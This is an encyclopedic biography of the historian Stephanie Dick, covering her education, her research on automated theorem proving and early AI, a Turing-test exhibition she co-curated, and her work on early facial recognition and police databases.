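# Stephanie Dick, historian of computing and artificial intelligence: career, research and public views

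## Education and the path to the history of computing

Stephanie Dick is a Canadian historian of mathematics, computing and artificial intelligence (AI), and an assistant professor in the School of Communication at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia. Most of her research concerns the United States after the Second World War, when digital computers were new and some researchers wanted them to reason. She studies what those researchers took reasoning to be and how they built their ideas into software. She also works on the early history of police databases.

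| Years | Place and position |
|---|---|
| 2002–07 | University of King's College and Dalhousie University, Halifax: BA |
| 2007–08 | University of Toronto: MA |
| 2008–15 | Harvard University: doctoral study, PhD in History of Science |
| 2014–17 | Harvard Society of Fellows: Junior Fellow, a three-year research position |
| 2017–21 | University of Pennsylvania: assistant professor |
| Since about autumn 2021 | Simon Fraser University: assistant professor |

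Most of these dates come from Dick's *Curriculum Vitae* (2018) and her faculty page at Simon Fraser University. Two are inferences. The CV gives no starting date for Harvard, but it lists a Canadian doctoral fellowship that began in 2008. Dick mentioned 13 years in the United States in a March 2023 interview with Simon Fraser, her present employer, for *Getting to Know Your CMNS Faculty* (2023). She had been at Simon Fraser for about a year and a half by then.

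### History of science and automated theorem proving

History of science is the academic study of how scientific knowledge, methods and standards arose and changed. Historians of science work in archives, and their accounts often conflict with those that scientists and engineers give of their own fields. In Simon Fraser University's *What does the AI-enabled future look like?* (2025), Dick used AI as an example. Technologists usually tell its history through a few inventors, such as Alan Turing and John McCarthy, and a founding event, the 1956 Dartmouth summer conference that gave the field its name. Academic historians, she said, look for broader origins, including industrialization, the rise of management science and the labour of workers whom the familiar accounts leave out.

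Dick summarized her view of science in an alumni quotation in University of King's College's *HOST Plus*: "Science is a human activity, done by human beings, who are very complicated." She added that the networks of power, technology and politics in which scientists live make their way into the content of their work. This is a stronger claim than that scientists make mistakes or that money decides which topics they pursue.

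In her 2023 interview with Simon Fraser University, Dick said that what counts as a mathematical proof has changed many times and differs between cultures, countries and even institutions. Many readers would accept a similar claim about medicine but resist this one. A proof is a chain of reasoning that establishes a mathematical statement from accepted starting points, and a sound one is supposed to hold everywhere and for good. A historian can make Dick's claim without doubting any particular theorem. She only has to show that mathematicians have disagreed about which arguments settle a question, and that the winning standard later came to look inevitable. Dick added that mathematics still offers powerful tools.

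Automated theorem proving, the subject of her doctoral work, means programming computers to find proofs or to help people find them. For example, a program that starts with the statements "a" and "if a, then b" can apply a rule of logic to prove "b". That step requires no insight. But with dozens of starting statements and several rules, a program has an enormous number of permissible next steps, and it needs some way to guide its search because nearly all of them don't help complete the proof.

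Early researchers disagreed about how much mathematical work a computer could take on. *Coded Collaboration*, the STS Circle at Harvard's notice for a talk Dick gave there in 2013, describes the range of views. Some researchers pictured computers as plodding "slaves" that would take over the tedious parts of mathematics. Others saw them as "mentors" or "collaborators" with something new to offer, and others expected them to do mathematical research on their own. Each group wrote software that reflected its view.

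Automated theorem proving is useful to a historian of AI for two reasons. It was among the first things American AI researchers tried, as Dick (2013) pointed out in *Reformalism*, a conference abstract. It was also an important test of ideas about the mind. In a research statement for the University of Pennsylvania, Dick wrote that people had long considered proof an exclusive and exemplary feat of human reasoning. Anyone who set out to automate it therefore had to decide what mathematicians do when they reason or use intuition, and whether a computer could do the same or should do something else.

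### From debating to King's College

Dick is from Calgary and debated competitively in high school, making Canada's national team in 2002. She planned to study philosophy and then go to law school, a common route for debaters that often led to politics. In the 2023 interview with Simon Fraser University, she said she had thought of law as the discipline for asking how people live together and how societies work. She had never met an academic when Josh Judah, one of the national team's coaches, told her she would love the great-books program at the University of King's College in Halifax, Nova Scotia. She applied on his advice.

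Dick came to the University of King's College in 2002, planning to stay only for its one-year Foundation Year Program and finish her degree elsewhere, according to the college's *During a return to King's, Dr. Stephanie Dick reflected on the importance of uncertainty*. She stayed until 2007. The program covered philosophy, political science, literature and science, beginning with the *Epic of Gilgamesh* and ending with late twentieth-century postmodernism. She later said the year persuaded her that academics, rather than lawyers and policy makers, got to the heart of things.

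The weeks on knowledge of nature interested her most, and she has singled out the early modern dispute over experiment. Some philosophers of the period thought people should learn about nature by observing its ordinary course and working out its laws from that. Others increasingly preferred experiments, which produce effects that would never happen by themselves. The first group had a reasonable worry that effects produced in an apparatus might not be evidence about the world outside it. Experiment is now so much a part of science that this worry is hard to take seriously. This struck Dick, who learned from the debate "how recent and unsettled our commitments in science actually are".

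Two courses at King's deepened her interest. In one, with the historian of science Gordon McOuat, students from different disciplines read about Einstein's theory of relativity as both physics and philosophy. Dick called it her first look at rigorous scientific work and at the effort to say what such work means. She then enrolled in the honours program in the History of Science and Technology because she thought it was the best place to ask how people come to know the world.

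The other course was a close reading of the *Timaeus*, Plato's dialogue on the making of the cosmos. The teacher knew the text well but let the students struggle with it, and Dick concluded that working something out can matter more than the result. She applies the same idea to science. She told the University of King's College that making knowledge includes making mistakes, and that anyone who looks only at the finished product will miss the uncertainty that went into it.

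Dick gave these recollections in 2018 and 2023, when she was already a professional historian with a settled view of science as contested and unfinished. People tend to remember the teachers and books that fit what they became, so the facts she reports (the debating, the abandoned plan for law, the choice of honours program) are more reliable than the lessons she draws from them. She doesn't mention computers or AI in her memories of King's.

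### The degrees, and the question of mathematics

Dick received her BA from King's and Dalhousie in 2007, with first-class combined honours in History of Science and Technology and in Philosophy. Her honours thesis won a King's University Medal. A year later she completed an MA in History and Philosophy of Science and Technology at the University of Toronto, where she was also a teaching assistant in a history of science course for engineering students. She has said very little about Toronto in interviews, though she has talked at length about King's. She then began her doctorate in Harvard's Department of the History of Science under Peter Galison, a historian of physics, and spent the academic year 2012–13 as an exchange scholar at the University of Chicago.

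Dick trained as a historian and philosopher of science, and her 2018 CV lists no degree in mathematics. The CV doesn't list individual courses, so she may have studied some mathematics at university.

Dick's research and her contact with mathematicians are evidence that she knows the mathematics she writes about. Her research depends on following arguments in formal logic and the programs that carried them out. Her dissertation committee included Barry Mazur, a Harvard mathematician. In 2012, while still a student, she gave an invited talk on computing and proof at the joint meeting of the American Mathematical Society and the Mathematical Association of America, and she spoke at mathematical society meetings again in 2013 and 2015. None of this amounts to a qualification in mathematics, but it does mean that mathematicians had repeated chances to judge her account of their subject and kept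 asking her to speak.

Dick's way of lecturing also requires her to understand the technical material. She told Simon Fraser University that she dislikes both of the usual ways of handling technical content, which are to dismiss it as something the audience need not understand or to open with a differential equation. She uses "baby problems" instead. If a talk depends on a hard construction in Gentzen's version of predicate calculus, a formal system for writing out proofs step by step, she explains a miniature version built from a statement like "a implies b".

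In Penn Today's *Diving into code to illuminate the history of computing*, Dick said she has spent her whole career "triangulating" between the history of science, philosophy and mathematics, though she does not present herself as a mathematician. She told the University of King's College that people show "incredible deference to mathematicians", and that she would like to demystify the kind of intelligence they are deferring to.

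### Instruments, chatbots and a play

Dick's first recorded work on computing dates from soon after she reached Harvard. From 2009 to 2012 she was a cataloguer at the university's Collection of Historical Scientific Instruments, where she dealt with about 500 objects related to mathematics, navigation, calculation and computing. In 2010 she gave a guest lecture on the mainframe computer. Her first two research publications came out in 2011. One is a catalogue entry on surveying instruments by Michel Coignet, for a volume on prints and knowledge in early modern Europe. The other, *AfterMath* (Dick 2011), is a journal article about researchers near Chicago who searched for proofs together with a computer program.

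Dick has explained why she gave up law for the history of science, but in her interviews with King's and Simon Fraser University she does not explain why she moved from early modern experiment to modern computing. Her work with the instruments may have led her to computers. According to a biography that Simon Fraser's *AI beyond the hype* carried for a 2024 event, she had worked on AI for more than fifteen years, which goes back to about 2009, the year the cataloguing began. But she may just as easily have been interested in computing already and looked for a job among calculating machines for that reason. She told King's that although her work looks at machines, she is fascinated by people and the new ways they think when they develop software.

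In 2011, Dick spoke to the History of Science Society in Cleveland on "The Geometer in the Machine: Diagrammatic Heuristics and Early Artificial Intelligence", her first conference talk to name AI in its title. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a search for a solution without guaranteeing one. Diagrams can supply such rules in geometry. A student who sees from a drawing that two angles are clearly unequal won't try to prove them equal, although the drawing itself isn't a proof. The topic combines the two halves of her later dissertation, the habits of human mathematicians and the attempt to give a computer something that serves the same purpose.

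In the 2011–12 academic year, Dick held a curatorial fellowship at the instrument collection and helped prepare an exhibition for the centenary of Turing's birth. "Go Ask A.L.I.C.E.: Turing Tests, Parlor Games, & Chatterbots" ran from 11 September to 20 December 2012. She curated it with Sophia Roosth, an assistant professor, and James Bergman, a fellow doctoral student. A.L.I.C.E., the Artificial Linguistic Internet Computer Entity, is a chatbot.

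The exhibition started from the game Turing proposed in 1950 to approach the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden players, one human and one computer, and tries to tell which is which. If the interrogator takes the computer for the human, the computer can be said to "think". The curators were interested in what the Collection of Historical Scientific Instruments' *Go Ask A.L.I.C.E* calls the "strange afterlife" of this idea in science, commerce and popular culture, including the Loebner Competition, a contest that tried to turn the parlour game into a real test.

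Visitors could play the interrogator, handle punch cards and examine two of the Enigma machines whose cipher Turing had helped to break, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Alan Turing at 100* (2012). An undergraduate, Ben Kuhn, had written a chatbot for a Depression-era teletype machine. When he typed a greeting, it printed, "The explanation is rather complicated." Another display covered ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist. Its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, was dismayed when his secretary asked to be left alone with it. The curators mentioned Turing's conviction for homosexuality and his death only briefly. Dick told the newspaper that they had wanted "some gestures to that part of the story without making it central".

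In November the exhibition led to a public panel on thinking machines. Andrew Whitacre, of MIT's media studies program, listed Galison, Roosth, and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Searle among the speakers.

Three people made the exhibition, so it is a poor guide to what Dick herself thought about AI, and the play that accompanied it is a better one. Her CV lists her as the play's writer and director, but on her page at the University of Pennsylvania's *Go Ask A.L.I.C.E* she says she "compiled" the script, and the newspaper described the play as made from transcripts of conversations between people and computers. Five actors from the American Repertory Theater's graduate institute performed it on 19 and 20 September 2012.

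Turing had the players in his game communicate in writing so that the interrogator could not see or hear them and would judge only their words. Dick's staging dropped this condition by having actors speak every line, including the machines'. She wanted the audience to ask what meaning the human form gives to language, and why Turing might have removed that form when he defined thinking.

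## Proof by computer: the Harvard dissertation, the Society of Fellows and the book

Dick finished her doctorate in 2015 with a dissertation titled "After Math: (Re)configuring Minds, Proof, and Computing in the Postwar United States". It is about what happened to proof and ideas about reasoning when American researchers tried to automate them after the Second World War.

In the abstract for her Cambridge lecture *After Math*, Dick (2017) quoted a 1958 prediction that computers would in the long run change the nature of all mathematical activity. She wrote that everyone in the field thought computers could contribute something new to mathematics, but that they disagreed about almost everything else, including what should count as a proof. They described the computer as anything from a slave to an independent researcher. In an earlier talk at Microsoft, also titled *After Math*, Dick had pointed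 out that these descriptions also ranked the tasks of mathematics. Calling the computer a slave, for example, implies that the work it takes over is the lowly part.

Galison, her adviser, held posts in history of science and physics and directed the instrument collection where Dick had been a cataloguer. Her CV lists three other committee members. Stefan Helmreich, an anthropologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had studied scientists who tried to create artificial life on computers. Dick lectured on computing and proof in his course in 2011 and 2014. Barry Mazur could judge the mathematics. Jimena Canales, a historian of science, had written about how scientists learned to measure very short times. This range of expertise suited a dissertation about mathematicians' working habits and equipment as well as their theorems.

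### A fellowship that began before the degree

Dick became a Junior Fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows in 2014, a year before she received her PhD. Under the society's *Nomination Procedure*, fellows may study for a PhD but no other degree. According to a call for nominations that the Mary Jaharis Center (2020) circulated, most fellows receive the doctorate just before they start, and the rest should be writing their dissertations and ready to finish within a year. Both documents are later than Dick's election, but her dates fit them.

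Scholars cannot apply for the fellowship; someone who knows their work has to nominate them. Under the current rules, fellows live near Harvard for three years, do research full-time and attend three society meals a week. They take no examinations, need not publish and may not teach. The Harvard Society of Fellows' *Past Junior Fellows* includes Galison (1980–83) and Thomas Kuhn (1948–51), who later wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Dick's fellowship overlapped with that of Alma Steingart, another historian of modern mathematics.

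Dick turned down a three-year position at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin to take the fellowship. She gave about twenty talks between 2015 and 2017, and her subject widened. In 2016 she spoke about MACSYMA, a program for doing algebra, and QED, a plan to put all of mathematics into one computer system. She later used both in her argument about the politics of automated proof.

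### A small proof by refutation

A small example shows how a computer's route to a proof can differ from a person's. If you know that your keys are in your coat or your bag, and that they are not in your coat, you conclude at once that they are in your bag. In logical notation, where P stands for "the keys are in the coat" and Q for "the keys are in the bag", the task is to prove Q from "P or Q" and "not P".

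Many theorem-proving programs work by refutation. They assume the opposite of what they are trying to prove and look for a contradiction:

1. P or Q (given).
2. Not P (given).
3. Not Q (assumed, as the opposite of the goal).
4. Q (from lines 1 and 2, because P and "not P" cancel and leave Q).
5. Contradiction (from lines 3 and 4).

The assumption in line 3 must therefore be false, so Q is true.

Line 4 is already the answer, and a person would stop there. The program continues because its only test for success is reaching a contradiction. It could also have combined lines 1 and 3 to get P, which contradicts line 2. That proof would be equally valid, even though Q never appears on a line of its own.

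Mathematicians also use contradiction, and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is often taught that way. But they choose it when it seems likely to help, while a refutation program uses it every time. The rule that cancels P against "not P" is called resolution, and the logician John Alan Robinson published it in 1965. It suits a computer because a program can apply one rule repeatedly without any information about keys, coats or numbers.

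Ignoring meaning is also a weakness. Another fact might be that if the keys are in the coat, the coat is heavy. A program can write this as "not P or R" and combine it with line 1 to get "Q or R", meaning that the keys are in the bag or the coat is heavy. This is true but useless, and a person would never have considered the coat's weight, but a program needs further instruction to ignore it.

Before resolution, researchers had mostly tried to copy the way people solve problems, according to *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013), a paper on a later attempt to do the same. Resolution then improved so quickly that most of them gave this up and concentrated on solving problems by whatever method worked. Woody Bledsoe, whose work on facial recognition Dick later came across, tried to combine the two approaches, using human-style rules of thumb to split a problem into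 smaller ones and resolution to solve those.

Ochigame (2023), in *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor*, took two ideals of proof from the philosopher Ian Hacking. A proof meets the "Cartesian" ideal if a person who has studied it can hold all of it in mind at once, and the "Leibnizian" ideal if someone can check every line mechanically. The proof about the keys meets both, but a refutation with ten thousand lines can meet only the second. Mathematicians who want to know why a theorem is true may find such a refutation disappointing even if they accept every step.

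### AURA and its users

Dick's first article on automated proof appeared in the history of science journal *Isis* in 2011. It is about people who worked for years with the Automated Reasoning Assistant, or AURA, a program that a team at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago developed in the 1970s and 1980s. In her abstract, Dick credited new results in pure mathematics to a "hybrid humans+AURA system", rather than to the people or the program alone.

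The researchers decided how to express a problem in symbols and chose settings that determined which statements the program would pursue first. AURA then derived far more consequences than anyone could have worked out by hand. The researchers read the output for anything promising, changed the settings or the wording of the problem, and ran the program again.

One question that the Argonne team settled with its theorem prover came from the algebraist Irving Kaplansky and concerns semigroups. A semigroup is a set whose elements can be combined in pairs, with the grouping of longer combinations making no difference. For example, strings of letters form a semigroup because joining "ab" to "c" gives the same string as joining "a" to "bc". Spelling every string backwards reverses the order of the parts, so "ab" followed by "c" becomes "c" followed by "ba". A one-to-one mapping of a semigroup onto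 itself that reverses order in this way is called an antiautomorphism. Spelling backwards is also an involution, because doing it twice restores the original string.

Kaplansky had asked whether a finite semigroup could have an antiautomorphism but no involution. The Argonne researchers found that it could, and that the smallest examples have seven elements. The program helped them build and examine candidates rather than calculating the answer in one run. Once they had an example, other mathematicians could confirm that such semigroups exist by checking its multiplication table, without having to trust the program. It is harder to check that there are no smaller examples, because that requires ruling out every smaller candidate.

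Dick wrote that working with AURA changed the researchers' mathematical intuition. The division of work suggests how. Mathematicians usually develop a feeling for which ideas will lead to a proof, but AURA's users also needed a feeling for how the program would behave, such as which way of writing a problem would keep it from producing thousands of useless statements. This resembles an experimenter's knowledge of an instrument, and Dick described the practices at Argonne as experimental.

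She also called the exchanges between people and program "negotiations". The word comes naturally to scholars in science studies, who often treat instruments and other nonhuman things as participants in research. It fits in that the researchers couldn't make AURA do whatever they liked and had to change their plans in response to its output, but AURA had no aims of its own to bargain for. The evidence supports the plainer claim that the program's limits and behavior changed how its users thought.

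Ochigame reads the article as showing that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s already knew that automated proving needed human insight at certain points. Ochigame went further and called this need inevitable. Human insight was certainly needed at Argonne, but AI models were finding proofs of major open problems by 2026, so the claim is no longer safe as a general rule.

### Simon's model of reasoning on a real computer

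The social scientist Herbert Simon had taken the opposite approach in the 1950s, starting with a theory of how people think. Dick wrote about him in "Of Models and Machines: Implementing Bounded Rationality", published in *Isis* in 2015. Simon objected to economists' picture of a person who knows all the options, calculates their consequences and picks the best. Daston (2015) explains his alternative in *Simon and the Sirens*, a commentary in the same issue. People have limited information and limited ability to calculate, so they look for something good enough. Simon called this bounded rationality. For example, someone who needs a flat takes the first one that is affordable and close to work instead of inspecting every flat in the city.

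With Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw, Simon applied the idea to logic. Their program, the Logic Theory Machine, or Logic Theorist, tried to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The program often worked backwards. To prove B, it could look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A. Students use the same heuristic in geometry homework. It may not lead to a proof, but it avoids deriving everything that follows from the axioms.

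The program was meant to model human problem-solving, but it had to run on JOHNNIAC, a computer at the RAND Corporation in California with only a few thousand words of fast memory. The programmers could not know in advance how long a formula would become or how many smaller problems a proof would need, so they could not reserve a fixed space for each. They invented a way of storing information as linked lists, in which each item included the memory address of the next. A single formula could then be scattered across the machine's memory and grow or shrink as the program ran. People who prove theorems on paper do not keep track of the numbered location of each next symbol, so this part of the program did not resemble human problem-solving. Linked lists became a basic tool of computer science.

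Dick concluded that thinking and tools are harder to separate than Simon's theory implied. Simon placed the limits on reasoning inside the person, in memory and powers of calculation. But when he and his colleagues turned the theory into a program, many of the limits they faced were those of the JOHNNIAC computer, and the methods they devised suited that machine. Dick had made a related point in her 2013 conference abstract, where she argued that automating proof changed the objects and practices of mathematics, largely because of the particular machines researchers used.

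Simon could reasonably reply that a model doesn't have to resemble its subject in every detail. The Logic Theorist could be a fair model of problem-solving even if its memory worked quite differently from a person's. Simon and his colleagues had also run a version without a computer. They gave index cards to his wife, his children and some graduate students, and each person acted as one component of the program. The procedure worked without JOHNNIAC, which suggests that the linked lists were not essential to it.

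The index cards support Simon's position less than they seem to, however. The family was imitating a program, and a group of people each carrying out one routine doesn't show how one person thinks about logic either. The computer's limits could also affect the results, not just the storage. If the Logic Theorist failed to prove a theorem because JOHNNIAC ran out of memory, a researcher would be wrong to treat the failure as evidence about human reasoning rather than about JOHNNIAC.

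The history of the Logic Theorist is good evidence that a working program doesn't show which of its features belong to the theory of the mind and which belong to the machine, and that someone has to sort them out. It isn't evidence for the larger claim that human thinking itself depends on tools. That claim needs evidence about people, and there is plenty elsewhere, such as how badly most people do long division without paper.

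Daston raised another difficulty for Simon, writing that there is a difference between "conceding that one has bad eyesight and deliberately donning a blindfold". Long before computers, some mathematicians had decided to exclude intuition from proofs and allow only steps that followed fixed rules. A program that reasons without insight may therefore reflect a restriction that mathematicians chose rather than a limit that people cannot escape.

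### Hao Wang and "The Marxist in the Machine"

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. In the late 1950s, the logician Hao Wang wrote programs that proved many of the same theorems without trying to copy human reasoning. They proved more than 200 theorems from the book in a few minutes of computing time, and Wang boasted about it. In Daston's view, Dick's attention to how researchers built the rival programs shows that two procedures may look like the same kind of rationality but be different.

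Wang is the Marxist in the title of Dick's article "The Marxist in the Machine", published in 2023 in *Osiris*, an annual journal on the history of science. She gave a talk with the same title at the University of Chicago in 2017. Newell and Simon regarded minds and computers as "species of the same genus" because both processed symbols. According to Ochigame's summary of Dick's research, Wang instead emphasized the differences between people and machines and among human minds. Dick traced this emphasis to Wang's theory of reason, which he based partly on Marxist philosophy.

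The connection makes sense, because Marxists usually hold that people's ideas depend on their history and material circumstances. Someone who believes this has little reason to expect a single pattern of human reasoning that a program could copy, and is free to ask what a computer does well. But an engineer with no interest in philosophy could have reached the same design by noticing that it was faster. Wang's philosophy explains what he thought his programs had shown better than it explains their design. Newell and Simon took a successful program as evidence about the mind, while Wang could prove far more theorems without drawing that conclusion.

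### "Making Up Minds"

Dick has been turning this research into a book for years. In February 2019 she still used the dissertation's main title for a public lecture, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *History of Science Lecture* (2019). The Helix Center's *Stephanie Dick*, a speaker biography for an October 2019 event, described her as completing her first book, a history of automated theorem proving.

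The book's main title has since been *Making Up Minds*, but the subtitle has changed at least twice. In 2020 it was "Computing, Proof, and AI in the Postwar United States", according to *Stephanie Dick*, a biography for the Berlin arts festival transmediale. By March 2023 it was "Computing and Proof in the Postwar United States". In spring 2026 the Fields Institute (2026), a mathematics research centre in Toronto, announced the book as forthcoming with the subtitle "Automating Artificial Intelligence in the Postwar United States". The return of AI to the subtitle may reflect book buyers' interests in 2026 more than any change in the argument. The book does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

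Dick described its argument in her 2023 interview with Simon Fraser University. She set out to learn how computers came to produce proofs and whether people trusted them as they trusted mathematicians. She found that many researchers in the field thought they were solving a political or existential problem. Some wanted automated systems to take over decisions from fallible people and so serve American power after the war. Others wanted a database of proved mathematics as a monument to universal knowledge that they hoped would counter cultural relativism, the view that truth or value depends on one's culture. A third group wanted to make philosophy and abstract knowledge more useful.

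The second group is the easiest to identify. The anonymous QED manifesto of 1994 proposed a single computer system that would contain all important mathematical knowledge, with every proof checked by machine. The manifesto presented the system partly as a remedy for relativism. If people who disagreed about everything else could agree on a body of proved statements, the system would be evidence that some knowledge belongs to everyone.

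In her book chapter *The Politics of Representation*, Dick compared QED with MACSYMA, which researchers at MIT began developing in the late 1960s. Each project came with a story about what mathematics was and another about the values that automating it would serve. Both stories bore on the practical question of how to represent mathematics in a computer. QED's designers, for example, needed a formal language in which mathematicians could state every theorem, but mathematicians don't all accept the same starting assumptions. Some reject proofs that show a thing exists without giving a way to find it. QED was meant to rise above disagreement, but its designers had to take a position on such proofs or find a way to accommodate both sides.

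QED's supporters put their political hopes in writing, which is strong evidence that politics entered the field but weaker evidence that it drove the work. The manifesto also gave practical reasons, such as helping people cope with the growing volume of mathematics and making engineering more reliable, and people seeking money and volunteers have good reason to promise large benefits. The claim about American power is harder to assess because Dick named no one in the interview. RAND, where the Logic Theorist ran, did much of its research for the US Air Force. That shows who paid for the computer, but a researcher can take military money and care mainly about logic. Letters and private papers would be better evidence of what these people wanted, and Dick has worked in at least one such archive, Bledsoe's.

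## The Penn years: what counts as intelligence, and computers in policing

Dick joined the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in 2017 as an assistant professor of history and sociology of science. Sociology of science is the study of how scientists' institutions, working relationships and interests affect their research. Her department also covers medicine and technology.

Her teaching went beyond mathematics. Dick's CV from March 2018 lists a 2017 seminar called "Digital Democracy" and, in 2018, the graduate seminar "Cybercultures" and the lecture course "Information Age". For 2019 she planned "Proof" and a first-year seminar, "Making Up Minds", which had the same title as her book. The first undergraduate thesis she supervised at Penn was on electronic health records. Penn's mathematicians and computer scientists also invited her to speak about automated proof.

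Her plans for a second project changed during these years. Around 2018, the University of Pennsylvania research page described the project as a history of data structures, the ways programs organize information in memory. An array, for example, keeps items side by side, so a program can go straight to the thousandth item but may have to move hundreds of others to insert a new one. A linked list, like those in the Logic Theorist, makes insertion easy but is slower to search. Dick wrote that people use data structures to translate things "from the world or the page or the mind into the computer", and that each structure makes some operations more efficient than others.

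By December 2019 she was planning a second book on computers in American policing, according to Baillie (2019), a science writer at the university. The subjects are related because the designers of a police database also have to decide how to turn a person into a record.

### The 2019 essay on artificial intelligence

In 2019, Dick published a short essay, "Artificial Intelligence", in *Harvard Data Science Review*. It opens with a plaque that has hung at Dartmouth College since 2006 in honour of the 1956 workshop. The organizers based their 1955 funding proposal to the Rockefeller Foundation on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

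The conjecture implies that thinking does not require a brain. If reasoning consists of following formal rules, then anything that can follow the rules can reason, whether it is made of cells or circuits. Newell and Simon held this view, and it became dominant after the workshop. Researchers tried to identify the rules people follow in chess, medical diagnosis, mathematics and language so they could program them.

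Dick contrasted this with later AI, in which most researchers want a system that performs well by any means. Some game-playing programs learn entirely by playing against themselves, tracking which moves tend to lead to a win, without being told how a good human player thinks. McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organizers, disliked this change. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he complained that its designers had relied on brute force instead of trying to recreate human intelligence.

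Early researchers had also disagreed with one another. In the 1970s Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that experts solve problems mainly by using what they know and only secondarily by how they reason. His "knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists and put their knowledge into programs called expert systems. Others built neural networks, which originally imitated the connections between brain cells. Dick concluded that what counts as intelligence is "a moving target" in the history of AI.

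The change in researchers' aims does not establish this. AI researchers may have kept the same idea of intelligence while changing their view of how to build it, just as aircraft designers gave up flapping wings without changing what it means to fly. Researchers may also have stopped trying to build intelligence. Dick noted that many machine learning theorists would not describe their work as AI in the traditional sense. If they were aiming at something else, their methods are poor evidence of what they think intelligence is. Feigenbaum's disagreement with Newell and Simon is better evidence, but it may only have been about what produces intelligence, not what intelligence is.

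Dick's best example is older than the computer and comes from Daston's research on arithmetic. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, people admired rapid calculation as a sign of mathematical genius and celebrated Carl Friedrich Gauss for it. Meanwhile, the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony divided long calculations into simple steps for people with little education, and calculation became work for unskilled labourers and women. By the middle of the nineteenth century, people thought of the same calculations as mechanical and no longer took skill at them as a sign of intelligence.

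One could still argue that intelligence has a stable meaning, such as the ability to solve many kinds of unfamiliar problems. On that definition, de Prony's workers showed that arithmetic requires less intelligence than people had believed, but the concept itself didn't change. However, if people stop counting each ability as intelligence once a machine or a low-status worker has mastered it, the definition has little influence on whom they call intelligent. Daston's example therefore supports Dick's claim about what *counts* as intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether some stable ability underlies these changing judgments.

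The essay's description of AI is now dated. Dick wrote that machine learning systems overwhelmingly had one task, making accurate predictions, and showed a rather limited range of intelligent behavior. By 2026, models first trained to predict text could also write software and prove theorems. Because they learned largely from human writing, human behavior is again a model for AI, though now through training data rather than a theory of reasoning. This weakens her conclusion that the "human exemplar" had largely disappeared from the field.

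Her point about explanation has held up better. A model can predict that something will happen without any explanation of why. If a court's software rates someone as likely to commit another crime, that person may then have no reasoning to dispute.

### Bledsoe's facial recognition program

Dick's research on theorem proving led her to study computers in policing. She told Simon Fraser University that while working in Bledsoe's archive she discovered he had also designed the first facial recognition algorithm in the United States. His papers are at the University of Texas at Austin, where he was a professor for nearly three decades. He began the facial recognition work earlier, at Panoramic Research, a California company.

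Bledsoe (1963), in *A Facial Recognition Project Report*, proposed starting with a simplified problem, in which a machine would identify people from sharp photographs all taken from the same angle. In a second report, in March 1964, he moved on to photographs with different angles and lighting, and concluded that recognizing faces in a large group was beyond the technology of the time. To make the task easier, he considered having the machine sort people into broad categories first, for example by deciding whether someone was male or female and then whether the person was "Oriental". Both reports were for the King-Hurley Research Group, a front for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

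Bledsoe's next approach relied on a person for the hardest part, marking the facial features in a photograph. Taylor (2024), in *FRT in ‘Bloom’*, a history of facial recognition technology, explains that an operator did this with a stylus and an electronic tablet. The computer recorded the features' positions as coordinates and calculated distances between them. A list of 22 measurements then represented the face.

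Matching two photographs came to mean comparing numbers. Suppose the file has three measurements for each person, in millimetres: 62, 50 and 48 for Adams, and 66, 47 and 52 for Brown. A new photograph gives 63, 49 and 48. One simple method is to add the squares of the differences, which gives 2 for Adams (1 + 1 + 0) and 29 for Brown (9 + 4 + 16). Adams is the better match, but he may still be the wrong man, because some face in the file will always be the closest.

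The method works less well when people turn their heads, because turning changes the distances in a photograph. In her conference abstract *The Standard Head* (2018), Dick described how the developers tried to correct for this. They gave the program a "Standard Head" and assumed that every face shared its proportions, at least as a starting point for working out how far a head was turned or tilted.

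The program needed an assumption like this because a photograph doesn't record depth. If the tip of a man's nose is 3 centimetres in front of his eyes and he turns his head by 30 degrees, the tip moves sideways relative to his eyes by 3 × sin 30°, or 1.5 centimetres. A program that assumes a 2-centimetre nose corrects for only 1 centimetre of that movement, and treats the remaining half centimetre as a feature of his face.

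Errors of this kind are largest for people whose faces differ most from the standard. If the developers based the standard mainly on white men, the program would tend to work less well for everyone else. Dick wrote that the program offers a view of the "racial norms" in early facial recognition, and Bledsoe's proposal to sort by race is direct evidence of racial categories in the design. In 2020 the artist Trevor Paglen, using material he had obtained through Dick, exhibited a more famous image of the head, a large sculpture based on Bledsoe's measurements. Taylor described it as bald, white and possibly male, but this is weaker evidence because those features may reflect Paglen's choices rather than the heads the developers measured.

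Dick's abstract also describes how researchers at the University of Texas applied the program in the early 1970s to a daguerreotype, an early type of photograph, that some people believe shows the young Abraham Lincoln. Historians and reconstructive surgeons had already given conflicting opinions, and the program's result did not settle the matter. The experts disagreed about what would establish that two pictures showed the same man, so a computer could only add another standard.

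### The New York databank

New York created the New York State Identification and Intelligence System, or NYSIIS, in 1965. Its job was to collect, computerize and distribute criminal justice information, according to the New York State Archives' *Criminal Justice Services, Division of*. The state merged it into a larger agency in 1972. A University of Cambridge biography of Dick calls NYSIIS the first centralized law enforcement databank in the United States.

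Police departments mostly had photographs of people they had arrested themselves, so a witness looking through them was unlikely to find a suspect from another town. The New York State Identification and Intelligence System's *A New Personal Appearance Methodology Study* therefore proposed combining local files from across the state into a central file. But the agency's staff had consulted nine police forces and found that officers did not agree on how to describe a face, and that the quality of their photographs varied. They concluded that automating the existing methods would probably not improve them much.

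The agency hired the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory to study how witnesses recognize people and to design a computerized file of personal appearance. Police would search the proposed system by description, with unusual features such as scars and tattoos given more weight. Bledsoe's task, by contrast, was to match one photograph with another. The researchers also found that witnesses generally identified white people more easily than Black people. Such a result depends on who the witnesses are as well as whose faces they see, and a system built on it could pass the witnesses' difficulties on to the police.

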